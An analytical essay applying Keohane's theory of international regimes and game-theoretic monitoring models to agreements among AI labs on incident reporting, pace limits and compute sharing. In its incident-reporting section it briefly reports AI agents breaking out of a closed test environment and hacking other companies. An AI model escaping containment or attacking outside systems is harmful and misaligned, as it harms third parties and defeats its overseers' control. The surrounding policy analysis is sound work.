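# Keohane's theory of international regimes, applied to reporting and compute sharing among AI labs

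## International regimes and the AI arrangements in question

An international regime is a set of shared expectations and rules by which states deal with one another in one area of policy, such as trade, exchange rates or nuclear weapons. Political scientists took up the term in the 1970s and had to explain why governments usually keep to these rules even though no higher authority enforces them. The American political scientist Robert Keohane (1984) gave the best-known answer in *After Hegemony*. He argued that self-interested states can keep cooperating without a world government or a dominant power because regimes supply information about who is complying, make agreements easier to reach and link states' current dealings to later ones.

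Leaders of the largest AI companies spent much of 2026 proposing rules for one another. More than 1,200 employees of such companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier," which asks Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories say that competition keeps any one company from slowing down alone. The companies are rivals, none of them can dictate terms to the rest, and they can't see much of what the others would promise to do. Their situation is similar enough to the one Keohane describes to make the comparison worth trying, though it could fail because of the differences.

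### What counts as a regime

Stephen Krasner's *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982) gives the usual definition of a regime. A regime is a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures, stated or unstated, "around which actors' expectations converge" in one area of international relations. Principles are the members' shared beliefs about facts, causes and what is right. Norms are standards of behavior, expressed as rights and obligations. Rules require or forbid specific acts, and procedures are the customary ways of making collective decisions.

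The postwar trade regime had all four. Its core was the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a treaty that 23 countries signed in 1947. The principle was that open trade without favorites is valuable. The central norm was most-favored-nation treatment: a tariff cut that one member grants to another must apply to all members. Rules made this norm specific, for instance by banning discriminatory deals except under listed conditions. The procedures included long negotiating rounds and a provision for retaliation against rule-breakers. Keohane reports that members had used that provision only once by the early 1980s, to no effect. Even so, the volume of the industrial countries' exports fell only in the recessions of 1975 and 1982–83.

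Krasner distinguishes regimes from agreements, which may be single deals that lapse when power or interests shift. A regime outlasts such shifts and makes the next deal easier. One pledge by a few AI companies is therefore not a regime, though it could become part of one. As a working test, Keohane looks for injunctions that matter politically and are specific enough for others to identify a violation. A promise to develop AI "responsibly" fails this test because nobody could say when a company had broken it.

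Susan Strange criticized the concept of regimes in the volume that Krasner's essay introduced. She argued that talk of regimes hides the power and interests behind them, and that the arrangements break down as soon as either changes. If that holds for AI companies too, a reporting rule will last only as long as it suits the strongest of them.

### Two labs and a risky training run

Developers create current AI models through training runs, which are long computations that adjust a model's internal numbers to improve its output. Compute is the processing power this takes, measured in arithmetic operations. The largest runs use more than 10²⁵ operations, spread over many thousands of specialized chips. A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

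In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. In reinforcement learning, which follows, it learns, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Kaplan also remarks that labs rarely share data on how well their pretraining is going.

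Suppose two such labs, A and B, each promise to hold back a training run that both consider risky. Each must then decide, without seeing what the other does, whether to keep its promise. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

| | B holds back | B runs |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A runs** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

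If both labs hold back, each gets 3, because neither gains a lead but both have time to make the technology safer. If only one runs, it gets 5, in customers and a technical lead, and the lab that kept its word gets 0. If both run, each gets 1, since they bear the risk and neither gains on the other. Lab A does better by running whatever B does, because it gets 5 rather than 3 if B holds back and 1 rather than 0 if B runs. B reasons the same way, so both run and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

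To defect here means to break an agreement, openly or in secret, for one's own gain. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if defecting while the other lab cooperates yields more than mutual cooperation, which yields more than mutual defection, which yields more than being cheated (here, 5 > 3 > 1 > 0). Mutual cooperation must also yield more than the average of cheating and being cheated (3 against 2.5), or the labs could do better by taking turns cheating each other. Keohane uses the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1, which meet the same conditions.

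Payoffs depend on what the players value and whom they answer to, so the labs' position may not be the "classic prisoner's dilemma" that Axios calls it. Keohane illustrates how payoffs can change with two suspects who belong to the Mafia and keep quiet because they know what happens to informers. A lab whose leaders thought the risky run could end in disaster for everyone, including themselves, might rate running alone at 2 instead of 5. It would then want to hold back as long as it could trust the other lab to do the same, and the agreement would need to provide reassurance more than policing.

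Krasner notes that regimes have no role when each party wants only to maximize its margin over the others. In the table, that margin is zero whether both labs hold back or both run, so a lab that cared only about its lead would see no point in an agreement. Real labs probably care about both their lead and their absolute payoff. The 5-3-1-0 payoffs describe a middle case, with a strong temptation to run and a real common interest, where a regime could plausibly change the outcome.

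### Four promises, and what others would have to check

The table doesn't account for whether B finds out that A ran, which matters a great deal in practice. How easily B can find out depends on what the labs have promised.

**Reporting incidents.** A lab might promise to tell others when one of its models causes harm or escapes its controls. At the government level, the White House took steps in September 2026 to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A lab defects by not reporting an incident, so its partners need another way to learn of it. Sometimes victims can raise the alarm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked at least two other companies. But when an incident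 never leaves a lab's own servers, nobody outside the lab sees it.

**Reporting training and safety practice** covers a lab's day-to-day methods, tests and use of AI in its own research. For example, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it allocates compute. An outsider needs access to internal records to check such figures, and even then may be unable to publish the evidence. METR, an outside evaluator, had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

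In this kind of report, the details that would reassure a rival are often details the rival can use. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some of the company's internal training measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He conceded that they show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but judged shared safety measures more urgent.

**Limiting the pace of development.** Pachocki also proposed "common limits" that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached an agreed milestone. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar proposal eight days later, with safeguards required before each step up.

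Partners to such a limit must confirm that something is not happening, which is harder than confirming that it is. They also need a measure that means the same thing in every lab. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that perplexity per token (a token is a fragment of text that a model processes as a unit) fails this requirement. Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its score and would make its models look closer to any fixed limit. Kaplan notes that the measure also does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a lab could respect the limit and still make its models more capable in that second stage of training.

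One could instead cap the compute that labs spend on improving capabilities, but this requires deciding which activities count. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) look for a definition that companies cannot evade by relabeling their work. They observe that the simplest robust definition would count everything a lab does, but labs could then not put their remaining compute into safety research. Westover and Sheffield settle for a narrower definition that errs on the side of counting too much.

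**Sharing compute.** Labs could pool processing power, lend it to one another or hand it to a common body to allocate. A modest example is the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which the US National Science Foundation opened in 2024. Companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft contribute computing resources to it for researchers. The recipient can easily measure how much compute arrives, but it is harder for the lender to check how it is used. If a lab borrows compute for safety research and uses it for a more powerful model, the lender faces the same problem as a lab that has agreed with others to limit the pace of development.

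### From states to firms

Keohane's theory draws partly on economists' work on firms. He likens regimes to the "quasi-agreements" that the economist William Fellner found among oligopolists, the few large sellers who dominate a market. Courts will not enforce these understandings, but they let rivals form steady expectations of one another. Keohane also draws on Oliver Williamson's model of oligopoly to argue that regimes are easier to maintain than to create. In that model, firms need much better conditions to start cooperating than to continue.

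One of Keohane's own examples is a regime among companies. In 1928 the big international oil firms agreed where they would produce and how they would market their oil, and they still followed the norm against competing after the Second World War. Keohane counts this as a regime, "albeit a weak one." It broke down in the 1960s, as the governments of producing countries grew more assertive and independent companies entered the international market. The example supports applying the theory to AI labs, but the regime was also a cartel, and Keohane says bluntly that a regime can serve its members at everyone else's expense.

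The first difference between states and AI companies is access to courts. States have no government above them, whereas two companies in the same country can sign a contract and sue over it. Companies often choose not to. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes an accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, and the phrase "morally binding" suggests that it is unlikely to be enforced in court.

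Regulators matter more, because a government can order a lab to report and punish it for a false report. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to each lab, and cites the supervisors who work inside some banks as a precedent. Other arrangements fall between government regulation and private cooperation. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the three companies plan their own standards body, modeled on FINRA, the private organization that polices American brokerage firms under federal supervision. None of these arrangements reaches a lab in China, so the situation between an American lab and a Chinese one is much closer to the one Keohane wrote about.

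Shareholders can make labs less willing to cooperate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was preparing a stock listing, and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion, while its chief executive called for a slowdown. Investors who want growth this year raise the temptation payoff and make next year's cooperation less valuable to the lab. States rarely disappear, as Keohane remarks, but a lab may run out of money or sell itself to a rival, and a lab that expects either has less reason to protect its reputation.

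AI researchers change labs often, whereas diplomats seldom move to a rival's foreign ministry, so a lab that cheats needs the silence of people who may soon work for a competitor. Amodei describes a gentler form of the same pressure. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices decided their choice, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He has an obvious stake in this account and gives no figures, but the mechanism is believable, at least for practices that job candidates can see.

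Antitrust law is the one difference that could stop an arrangement before it starts. Governments are free to agree to almost any restraint on themselves, but competing firms are not. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination on pace are "legally challenging" without government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

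Labs have some means of enforcement that states lack, but they also face some temptations and prohibitions that states do not. Keohane notes in a footnote that concern for reputation restrains a party only if its conduct is not secret and the others can still retaliate, and this difficulty applies to labs as well as states. A hacked company can report the breach, and a borrower can measure the compute it receives, but a lab can keep a training method secret for years. The theory may therefore hold for one promise and fail for another made by the same labs, depending on which of Keohane's conditions each arrangement meets.

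## Keohane's argument and the conditions it sets

Keohane wanted to explain why international regimes outlasted the American dominance that had helped create them. After 1945 the United States dominated the non-communist world economy and helped set up the GATT and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency. By the late 1970s the American lead had shrunk, and so had the country's willingness to define its interests in ways that suited Europe and Japan. According to the theory of hegemonic stability, a leading view at the time, strong regimes need one dominant power to supply them, so the GATT and the IMF should have fallen apart. The United States broke the rules of the fixed exchange-rate system in August 1971, but both institutions survived, weaker than before.

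Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, blamed the failed prediction on a theory that covered who could supply a regime but ignored why governments would want one. In earlier work, he and Joseph Nye had noticed that regimes change later than the balance of power does, but they had assumed some inertia, which the 1982 article tries to explain. If Keohane is right, parties without a dominant member, such as the AI labs, could still have shared rules.

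Realists, the scholars who see world politics as a struggle among self-seeking states, expected little cooperation. Keohane accepts their premise that governments are rational and selfish, but argues that their pessimism doesn't follow from it. He also distinguishes cooperation from harmony, in which each party's selfish policy happens to suit the others. Cooperation requires parties to adjust their conduct to what others want. By that standard, even a formal pledge is harmony if every lab promises what it already does.

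### The paint factory and the laundry

Keohane tries to explain why governments first agree on a regime when they could negotiate the specific agreement they want, such as one on tariffs. His explanation starts from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that parties can often bargain to an efficient result even when one harms the other.

Keohane illustrates the point with a paint factory whose soot settles on the clothes that a laundry dries outdoors. The laundry could enclose its yard and install dryers for $20,000, which is less than the damage it suffers. The factory could stop the soot for only $10,000. If the law lets the laundry claim compensation, the factory will spend $10,000 to avoid a $20,000 judgment. If the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry can offer it between $10,000 and $20,000 to stop. At $15,000, the factory gains $5,000 and the laundry saves $5,000 compared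 with installing dryers. The soot stops in both cases, and the law determines only who pays.

Coase's theorem requires clear rules of liability (presumably backed by a government), perfect information and zero transaction costs. States have none of these. Because they are sovereign, a state harmed by another must bear the harm or pay the other to stop. Information is hard to get and unevenly spread, and transaction costs are high. Keohane therefore inverts the theorem, arguing that where its conditions fail, deals that would benefit everyone will often fail too, and that governments build regimes to supply part of what is missing.

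Lowering transaction costs doesn't always help, however, because small ones make agreements more stable. Coase's critics showed that without any, three or more parties could bargain forever, since any coalition may leave some member with a better offer elsewhere.

The inversion also accounts for the extra stage. Keohane expects a regime only where separate agreements would cost more than the same agreements inside a framework plus the framework itself. He puts this in words, but it is easy to write down. Let a separate agreement cost *a*, an agreement inside the regime cost *r*, and the framework cost *F*. For *n* agreements the regime pays if

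*n* × *a* > *n* × *r* + *F*, that is, if *n* > *F* / (*a* − *r*).

With *a* = 10, *r* = 4 and *F* = 30, a regime is worthwhile from the sixth agreement on. Two labs that want to postpone one training run therefore don't need a regime, but labs that expect many questions about incidents, thresholds and evaluators may well need one.

In chapter 6 of *After Hegemony*, Keohane sorts the functions of regimes into legal liability, transaction costs and uncertainty. The claim that regimes work through information, transaction costs and iteration is a reader's summary, which takes iteration, meaning repeated dealings among the same parties, from chapter 5. Keohane expects least from liability because governments guard their autonomy too closely to accept a superior authority. A regime can therefore offer only fragments of law, and its main value lies in stable expectations. Labs in one country can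 rely more on liability, since they have courts. Between an American and a Chinese lab, the lab at risk still has to offer the other something to drop a risky run.

### What partners need to know

Keohane ranks information above the other functions. He borrows his central example from the economist George Akerlof, who asked why good used cars are hard to sell. Suppose a sound car is worth $10,000, a defective one (a "lemon") is worth $4,000, and buyers think half the cars on offer are lemons. They will pay about $7,000, so an owner who knows her car is sound and wants $9,000 keeps it. The share of lemons rises, and buyers lower their offers again. Many buyers would pay $9,000 for a car they knew was sound, but they can't tell which cars are. A dealer with a good reputation can make some of these sales because customers trust what the dealer says about the car.

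The sale fails because the seller knows more than the buyer, and the buyer is aware of it. Ignorance alone would do less damage. The seller's assurances don't help much, since the owner of a lemon can give the same ones as the owner of a good car. A government needs to know how much a partner wants an agreement, whether it will keep to the spirit as well as the letter, and what it will do in a bad year, and these things are hard to convey in any case. Keohane cites the strategist Thomas Schelling, who in 1960 considered how a country could show that it was not planning a surprise attack. The country would have to let others check where its forces were, because telling the truth would not be enough.

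Keohane therefore concludes that governments that keep secrets well make worse partners. American officials complain that Washington leaks "like a sieve," but foreigners who can watch its internal quarrels can also judge how solid a commitment is. They discount a closed government's promises, as buyers discount used cars whose condition they can't judge. Openness can also make a government a less credible partner, because if its officials disagree in public, it may look unable to deliver. Keohane adds that information tends to get worse once an issue becomes a political fight at home, so cooperation can decline even if nobody's intentions have changed.

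Others will probably likewise trust a secretive lab's promises less, though the lab may accept this because secrecy also protects its lead. Outside evaluators can fill the car dealer's role. When Anthropic redacted much of what METR had found most informative, readers could still rely on METR's conclusions to the extent that they trusted METR. But an evaluator that depends on a lab for access is in a weaker position than a dealer who can refuse a bad car and sell another.

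Agreements can also make behavior worse, a problem that insurers call moral hazard. People with property insurance, for example, may take less care of their property. Keohane's example is that the US Federal Reserve could hardly let Bank of America or Citibank fail, so those banks could chase risky profits knowing that someone else would cover a disaster. A compute pool might have a similar effect, because a lab that can count on borrowing processors after a bad bet has less reason to keep any in reserve.

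Keohane distinguishes liars, who never meant to keep an agreement, from irresponsible partners, who sincerely promise more than they can deliver because they assume conditions will stay good. This second risk is why banks look into a borrower's circumstances before lending. A lab's chief executive might sincerely promise to delay a model and then run into a funding crisis. Asking about the lab's cash and its contracts with investors might have revealed that danger, but asking about the executive's intentions would not have.

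The parties most eager to join a regime may also have the least to contribute. Keohane applies this to research sharing, where weak states have much to gain and little to give, while the strong states it needs have little to gain and much to give. He cites a joint energy research program among oil-importing countries, where commercial interests and national rivalries seem to have blocked most cooperation. A pool for safety research or compute would probably attract trailing labs first, so a leading lab joining and contributing would be stronger evidence that the pool could succeed.

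Regimes ease these problems in fairly ordinary ways. They set standards by which members can judge one another's conduct, and they provide forums where members can exchange information. A secretariat can give all members roughly the same information. Officials who meet year after year become friends and occasionally see each other's confidential papers. Keohane counts this last effect as a benefit because officials who know their counterparts can predict what they will do. AI researchers who move between labs carry some of the same knowledge, although companies are more likely than foreign ministries to sue if confidential information is shared.

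### Cheaper agreements, and dearer ones

A regime saves effort partly by making it easier to bring people together. Members have a place to meet, a staff that prepares proposals, and rules they don't have to renegotiate for each question. Each further issue then takes less effort to settle than it would outside the regime.

Keohane argues that regimes save governments more work as "issue density" rises, meaning the number and importance of the issues in one policy area. In a dense area, agreements interfere with one another. A country may be unable to cut its industrial tariffs safely unless others cut their agricultural ones, and its warships' right to pass through a strait may depend on a wider settlement about territorial waters. Common rules spare governments from checking each new agreement against all the old ones. Keohane expects demand for regimes to rise as issues become more entangled,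 though he concedes that entanglement can also make a regime harder to negotiate.

Agreements also fall within broader ones, which Keohane calls nesting. A deal among the United States, Japan and the European Community on one particular tariff falls under the GATT. The GATT belongs to a larger set of arrangements that also covers money, energy, investment and aid, and these arrangements depend on military relations among the same countries.

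Haggard and Simmons (1987), in *Theories of International Regimes*, think that scholars of economic cooperation neglected security alliances. The countries that kept the postwar economic order going were mostly allies against the Soviet Union, and that alliance may explain their cooperation, the puzzle Keohane started from, at least as well as information and transaction costs do. If it does, we can learn less about AI labs from the survival of the GATT, because the labs have no comparable alliance.

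Nesting and grouping matter because they make side payments possible, in which a party gives way on one issue and gets something on another. These trades are difficult because world politics has no price system for favors and every trade creates a loser at home. Keohane points out that a government bureau won't gladly sacrifice its own concern because another bureau invokes the national interest. If one regime covers both issues, the same officials are more likely to handle both and can weigh the gain against the loss. Trades across regimes remain difficult and may get harder. A lab with many chips might be willing to exchange compute for a rival's openness about its training. That exchange will be easier to arrange if one body handles both subjects than if safety teams negotiate the reporting while infrastructure teams negotiate the compute.

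Keohane describes a norm he calls generalized commitment, under which members support one another without working out what each act will bring in return, and expect the same support when they need it. Without this norm, every package would have to benefit every essential member at once, and there is no time to put such a package together in a currency crisis. Similarly, a lab that finds a dangerous flaw in a method its rivals also use would have to warn them before discussing terms.

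Regimes make it easier to reach agreements that fit their rules and discourage those that don't. Under the GATT, two countries that agree to favor each other's goods commit a violation unless a listed exception applies. Nobody can stop them, but the violation justifies retaliation and affects how other members treat them on other matters. Similarly, if labs agreed that an outside evaluator must test every new model before release, a lab that quietly gave an important customer early access would be breaking a known rule, and its own employees could recognize the violation and object.

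### When one breach affects everything else

A party that plays the prisoner's dilemma only once does best by cheating. In chapter 5, Keohane argues that this changes when the same parties meet repeatedly. Cheating then brings an immediate gain but punishment in later rounds, so it is no longer worthwhile if the parties care enough about those rounds. He relies on the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who found that a strategy called tit for tat does well in many settings. A player using it begins by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move. The willingness to retaliate is essential because the other side gains by cheating a player who never retaliates.

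Regimes add to this repetition by linking issues. Keohane imagines a government whose nut and bolt manufacturers want import quotas. Considered alone, a quota would serve what he calls the government's "myopic self-interest." But it would break GATT rules, and other members might then refuse to open their markets to the country's semiconductors. The breach may even damage relations under other regimes the same governments belong to. A government that considers these consequences may follow a rule it would otherwise break.

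Keohane is skeptical that direct retaliation deters rule-breaking, because retaliating also harms the party that does it. When a breach hurts many members a little, each prefers to leave the punishment to someone else. Fear of setting a bad precedent is an even weaker deterrent, because a rule-breaker bears only a small part of the damage it does to the whole system.

Reputation works better because the harm falls on the offender. Other governments will demand better terms from it next time or refuse to deal with it. Keohane finds a parallel in the stateless societies that the anthropologist Elizabeth Colson described. People there discussed one another's conduct to predict it, and often the only public crime was "that of being a bad character." For reputation to restrain anyone, the parties must expect to deal with one another again, watch each other's behavior and give less weight to promises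 from those who have cheated.

Keohane adds that deception becomes less of a problem as a regime covers more issues and each one matters less compared with the whole. Quotas on nuts and bolts, for example, are a small part of trade relations. Most incident reports would likewise be a small part of relations among labs, so the mechanism could plausibly work for them. But if a secret training run produced a commanding lead, the lab that cheated might no longer need its partners' good opinion, and the rest of the relationship would matter too little to hold it back.

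Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, doubts that repetition alone will produce cooperation even among states. The game would have to go on indefinitely, but states know they can disappear. The stakes are also usually so high that they will defect for fear of exploitation unless they have an explicit agreement. Stein concludes that cooperation is possible but requires formal arrangements to catch cheating and secure compliance. Keohane expects states to last and writes mainly about trade and money, where a country can survive being cheated. Each seems right about his own kind of case. Labs deciding on a decisive training run look more like Stein's states, and labs filing routine reports look more like Keohane's.

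### Coordination and collaboration

Some agreements don't need that kind of policing. Stein distinguishes two problems that regimes solve. In the first, which he calls coordination, the parties want to avoid a mismatch but may disagree about how. Suppose two labs must agree on a format for incident reports. Lab A already uses format X and Lab B uses format Y, but reports in different formats are useless to both.

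| | B uses format X | B uses format Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses format X** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses format Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Each lab would like the other to switch, and they may argue about it for months. Once both have settled on X, though, B has no reason to leave, because using Y alone would give it 0 instead of 2. Stein calls such an arrangement self-enforcing in a strict sense, because a party that deviates immediately hurts itself, without anyone having to punish it. The same is true of a driver who ignores a traffic light.

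He calls the second problem collaboration. The parties must resist the urge to cheat, as in the prisoner's dilemma, so a collaboration regime needs ways to detect cheating and secure compliance, and it tends to be more formal.

Plans for AI labs usually involve both coordination and collaboration. Choosing a common way to measure perplexity is largely a coordination problem, with the usual disagreement over whose version to adopt. Reporting the measurement honestly and stopping at an agreed limit are collaboration problems. Success at coordination tells us little about whether collaboration will succeed. A standards body could agree on definitions within a few months and still have no way to find out who ignores them.

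Stein (1990), in *Why Nations Cooperate*, also objects to how Keohane handles information. Keohane assumes that governments want agreements, and then argues that they will want regimes more when information is hard to obtain. Stein replies that the demand for agreements itself needs explaining. He also finds it unclear whether Keohane would count an arrangement as a regime if it only informed parties whose interests already agree. Stein uses extradition treaties to show how little some parties need. In the nineteenth century, states began to pass their own laws on which offenders they would hand over. Some were content with informal reciprocity, while others wanted a treaty, but only as an assurance that the other side would behave predictably.

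Keohane had said that his model leaves out the domestic politics and ideology that make leaders want agreements, so Stein's objection identifies a limit of the theory more than a mistake in it. The limit matters a great deal for AI labs, because the value of better monitoring depends on the labs' preferences, which nobody can observe directly. If two labs would each rather hold back as long as the other does, good information may be enough to keep both from racing ahead. A lab that would prefer to go ahead alone would still be tempted to cheat, even with good information about its rival. In that case, information helps only if the rival can also see the lab cheat and is able to respond. A lab's public calls for restraint don't show which kind of lab it is, because both kinds could make them.

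### A checklist of conditions

Keohane's conditions are scattered through his discussion of how selfish governments could create a regime without a dominant power. They are collected below and applied to AI labs.

| Condition | Why cooperation depends on it | What to ask about AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared interests | Some agreement must leave every essential member better off | Do the leading labs prefer mutual restraint to an open race? |
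| Few actors | Each can notice and respond to what the others do | Will the number of frontier labs stay small? |
| Ability to monitor one another | Members can't respond to a breach they don't see | Which promises can outsiders check? |
| A valued future | Later losses must outweigh today's gain from cheating | Does any lab expect to win, or to fail, soon? |
| Reversible decisions | A member can withdraw when a partner cheats, which limits its loss | Can a lab take back what it gave? |

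Of Keohane's conditions, AI labs best meet the requirement for a small number of participants. When Keohane wrote, the world had about 150 states, but the OECD, the organization of advanced economies, had 24 members and the annual economic summits had seven. He thought groups of this size were small enough for their members to monitor one another. The White House accord of September 2026 had six corporate signatories. However, new companies can enter the field and increase the number of participants, as the independents did in oil.

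Small groups can also hold on to members by offering benefits that only members can get, an idea Keohane takes from the economist Mancur Olson. Organizations that lobby for everyone's benefit often do this. American farmers, for example, could buy cheap insurance through the Farm Bureau. Regimes do it too. Only members can borrow from the IMF, although its loans may steady the world economy for all. Compute is well suited to this purpose because a pool can shut out a lab that breaks its reporting duties, whereas a lower risk of disaster benefits even labs that never signed. That is a reason to tie reporting to compute sharing instead of negotiating them separately.

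Governments can usually reverse a concession when they learn that a partner has cheated, and Keohane says that this reduces the incentive to cheat, much as repetition does. A lab can likewise stop lending compute or restart a paused training run, though it won't get the lost months back. But it can't take back a training method once it has explained it to a rival. Disclosure is therefore the least reversible of these concessions, which is a reason for labs to disclose in small steps, each revealing a little and then waiting for the other.

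A regime may not form even if all five conditions hold. Keohane writes that creating one may take a dominant state's active effort or the pressure of a sudden, severe crisis. Once a regime exists, its members have already put in the effort to build it, and the information it produces makes it worth keeping even if they would have preferred somewhat different rules. This is his answer to the puzzle of the GATT and the IMF. It offers AI labs little reassurance, because they have yet to create a regime, which is the stage he considers hardest.

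Haggard and Simmons see the same weakness. They argue that functional theories, which explain an institution by what it does for its members, are better at showing when parties will want a regime than how or when they will get one. They also propose a strict test for showing that a regime matters. Its members must have acted as they did because the regime provided benefits they could not get elsewhere, or could not get as efficiently, or because they feared for their reputation under its rules. If a lab would have kept its promise for other reasons, its compliance would not meet this test.

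Parties that can't control events may still be able to share the losses. Keohane distinguishes control regimes, which restrain what members do, from insurance regimes, which compensate the unlucky. Under STABEX, a 1975 scheme, the European Community offered help to 46 African, Caribbean and Pacific countries when their earnings from certain export commodities collapsed. Insurance requires less power than control, but it makes sense only if members don't all suffer losses at once. A compute pool could help a lab whose data center burned down, but it could do much less in a worldwide chip shortage because every member would be affected.

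### Whom a regime serves

Keohane treats the decision to join a regime as voluntary, but he recognizes that calling a choice voluntary can be misleading. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes held that a promise made at gunpoint is binding, since the victim chose it over death. To avoid such absurd conclusions, Keohane looks first at who set the constraints and then at the choice made under them. During and just after the Second World War, the United States controlled the level of Britain's financial reserves and tightened its own hold on Middle Eastern oil. Both measures made it harder for Britain to resist American plans for the postwar economy. Britain agreed to the plans, though some of those who agreed thought them a regrettable necessity.

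A company that supplies rivals with chips or cloud services, or a government that decides who may buy advanced processors, could apply similar pressure before negotiations began. A smaller lab might then agree to a reporting rule because it would lose its compute if it refused, and its agreement would be weak evidence that the rule was good.

Outsiders may fare worse than reluctant members. Alliances and cartels exist to harm outsiders, and Keohane warns that this harm can exceed the members' gains. Haggard and Simmons acknowledge his warning but argue that he still tends to stress the functions that make everyone better off. They say that starting from common interests makes it hard to see how a regime can lock in inequality. Exporters of raw materials complained for years that the GATT served the powerful, and the international textile rules changed when they no longer suited importers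 in rich countries.

A regime that serves to keep competitors out could meet every condition on the checklist. Five leading labs might share an interest in excluding a sixth, watch one another closely and value future profits. If they adopted a reporting standard that they could afford and the sixth could not, it would be stable for the same reasons as a standard adopted in good faith.

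## Game models of agreements in which cheating is hard to see

Keohane lists being able to monitor partners and valuing the future as separate conditions. In a repeated game, neither helps much without the other, and we can use game theory to calculate how much monitoring is enough. Numbers below without a named source are illustrations, not estimates about real labs.

### How much detection a promise needs

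In the payoff table, a lab gets T = 5 for cheating a partner that keeps the agreement, R = 3 for mutual restraint and P = 1 for an open race. The discount factor *d* is the value of the next round relative to this one. Each time a lab cheats, its partner detects it that round with probability *q*. In this model, there are no false alarms, and the partner cooperates until it detects cheating, after which both labs race forever.

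A lab that keeps its promise gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − *d*) today. If it cheats once and then goes back to restraint, it gains T − R immediately. With probability *q* the partner notices, and from the next round on the lab gets P instead of R. That stream of losses is worth *d*(R − P)/(1 − *d*) today. Honesty therefore pays at least as well as cheating when

*d* × *q* × (R − P)/(1 − *d*) ≥ T − R.

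The same condition rules out cheating in every round, because each further round offers the lab the same gamble.

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, both differences equal 2, so the condition simplifies to *q* ≥ (1 − *d*)/*d*. When *d* is 0.9, *q* must be at least 0.11, so a partner who misses eight violations in nine can still deter cheating. When *d* is 0.6, *q* must be at least 0.67. Below a *d* of 0.5, even certain detection does not deter cheating, because the lab cares too little about what happens after the partner finds out.

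The discount factor reflects both a lab's patience and how likely it thinks the game is to continue. Suppose a lab with a *d* of 0.9 comes to believe that it has a one-in-ten chance per round of going bankrupt or being sold. Its effective *d* falls to 0.81, and the detection rate needed to deter it from cheating doubles to about 0.23. The amount of monitoring an agreement needs therefore depends partly on how long lab leaders expect the race to last.

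### A lead that nobody can take back

So far a cheater has gained only a few good rounds. Suppose that each round of secret cheating also has a chance *h* of winning a decisive prize W, which ends the game. A hidden training run might, for example, produce a model so capable that rivals can never catch up. Cheating in every round is then worth

[T + *h*W + (1 − *h*) × *d* × *q* × P/(1 − *d*)] / [1 − (1 − *h*) × *d* × (1 − *q*)].

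The numerator is what the lab gets this round plus what it can expect if its partner catches it. The denominator accounts for the chance that the lab isn't caught and cheats again.

With *d* = 0.9, *q* = 0.3 and no prize, honesty is worth 30 and cheating 20.8, so the agreement holds. Adding a prize of W = 100 with *h* = 0.05 raises the value of cheating to 31.3 while honesty stays at 30, so the agreement fails. Raising the detection rate *q* to 0.34 would be enough to deter cheating. But if the prize were worth more than about 330, no detection rate would be high enough, because the lab could win in the same round in which it cheated.

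Keohane's condition of reversibility, that a member can limit its loss by withdrawing, fails here. In the game without a prize, discovering cheating late is still useful because the cheater loses the gains from cooperation in every later round. A decisive win ends the game, so discovery after that point can't punish the cheater in this way. The honest lab can restart its own paused training run, but that no longer restores its position. Monitoring therefore has to catch the cheater before its lead becomes decisive, even if the cheating is very likely to be discovered eventually.

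The prize calculation assumes that labs can win decisively only by cheating in secret and that they know roughly what winning is worth. Real labs may disagree on both points. If one lab doubts that any lead could be decisive, it is playing the first game, while its partner may be playing the second.

### False alarms

Monitoring can also make an innocent party look guilty. The standard treatment is Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), which models a cartel whose firms agree to restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not what the others produce. The price falls when a firm overproduces, but also when demand happens to be weak.

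The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all go back to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods (a price war) and then resume cooperating. A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely. The arrangement is stable when the extra profit from producing a little more equals the extra expected loss from setting off a price war.

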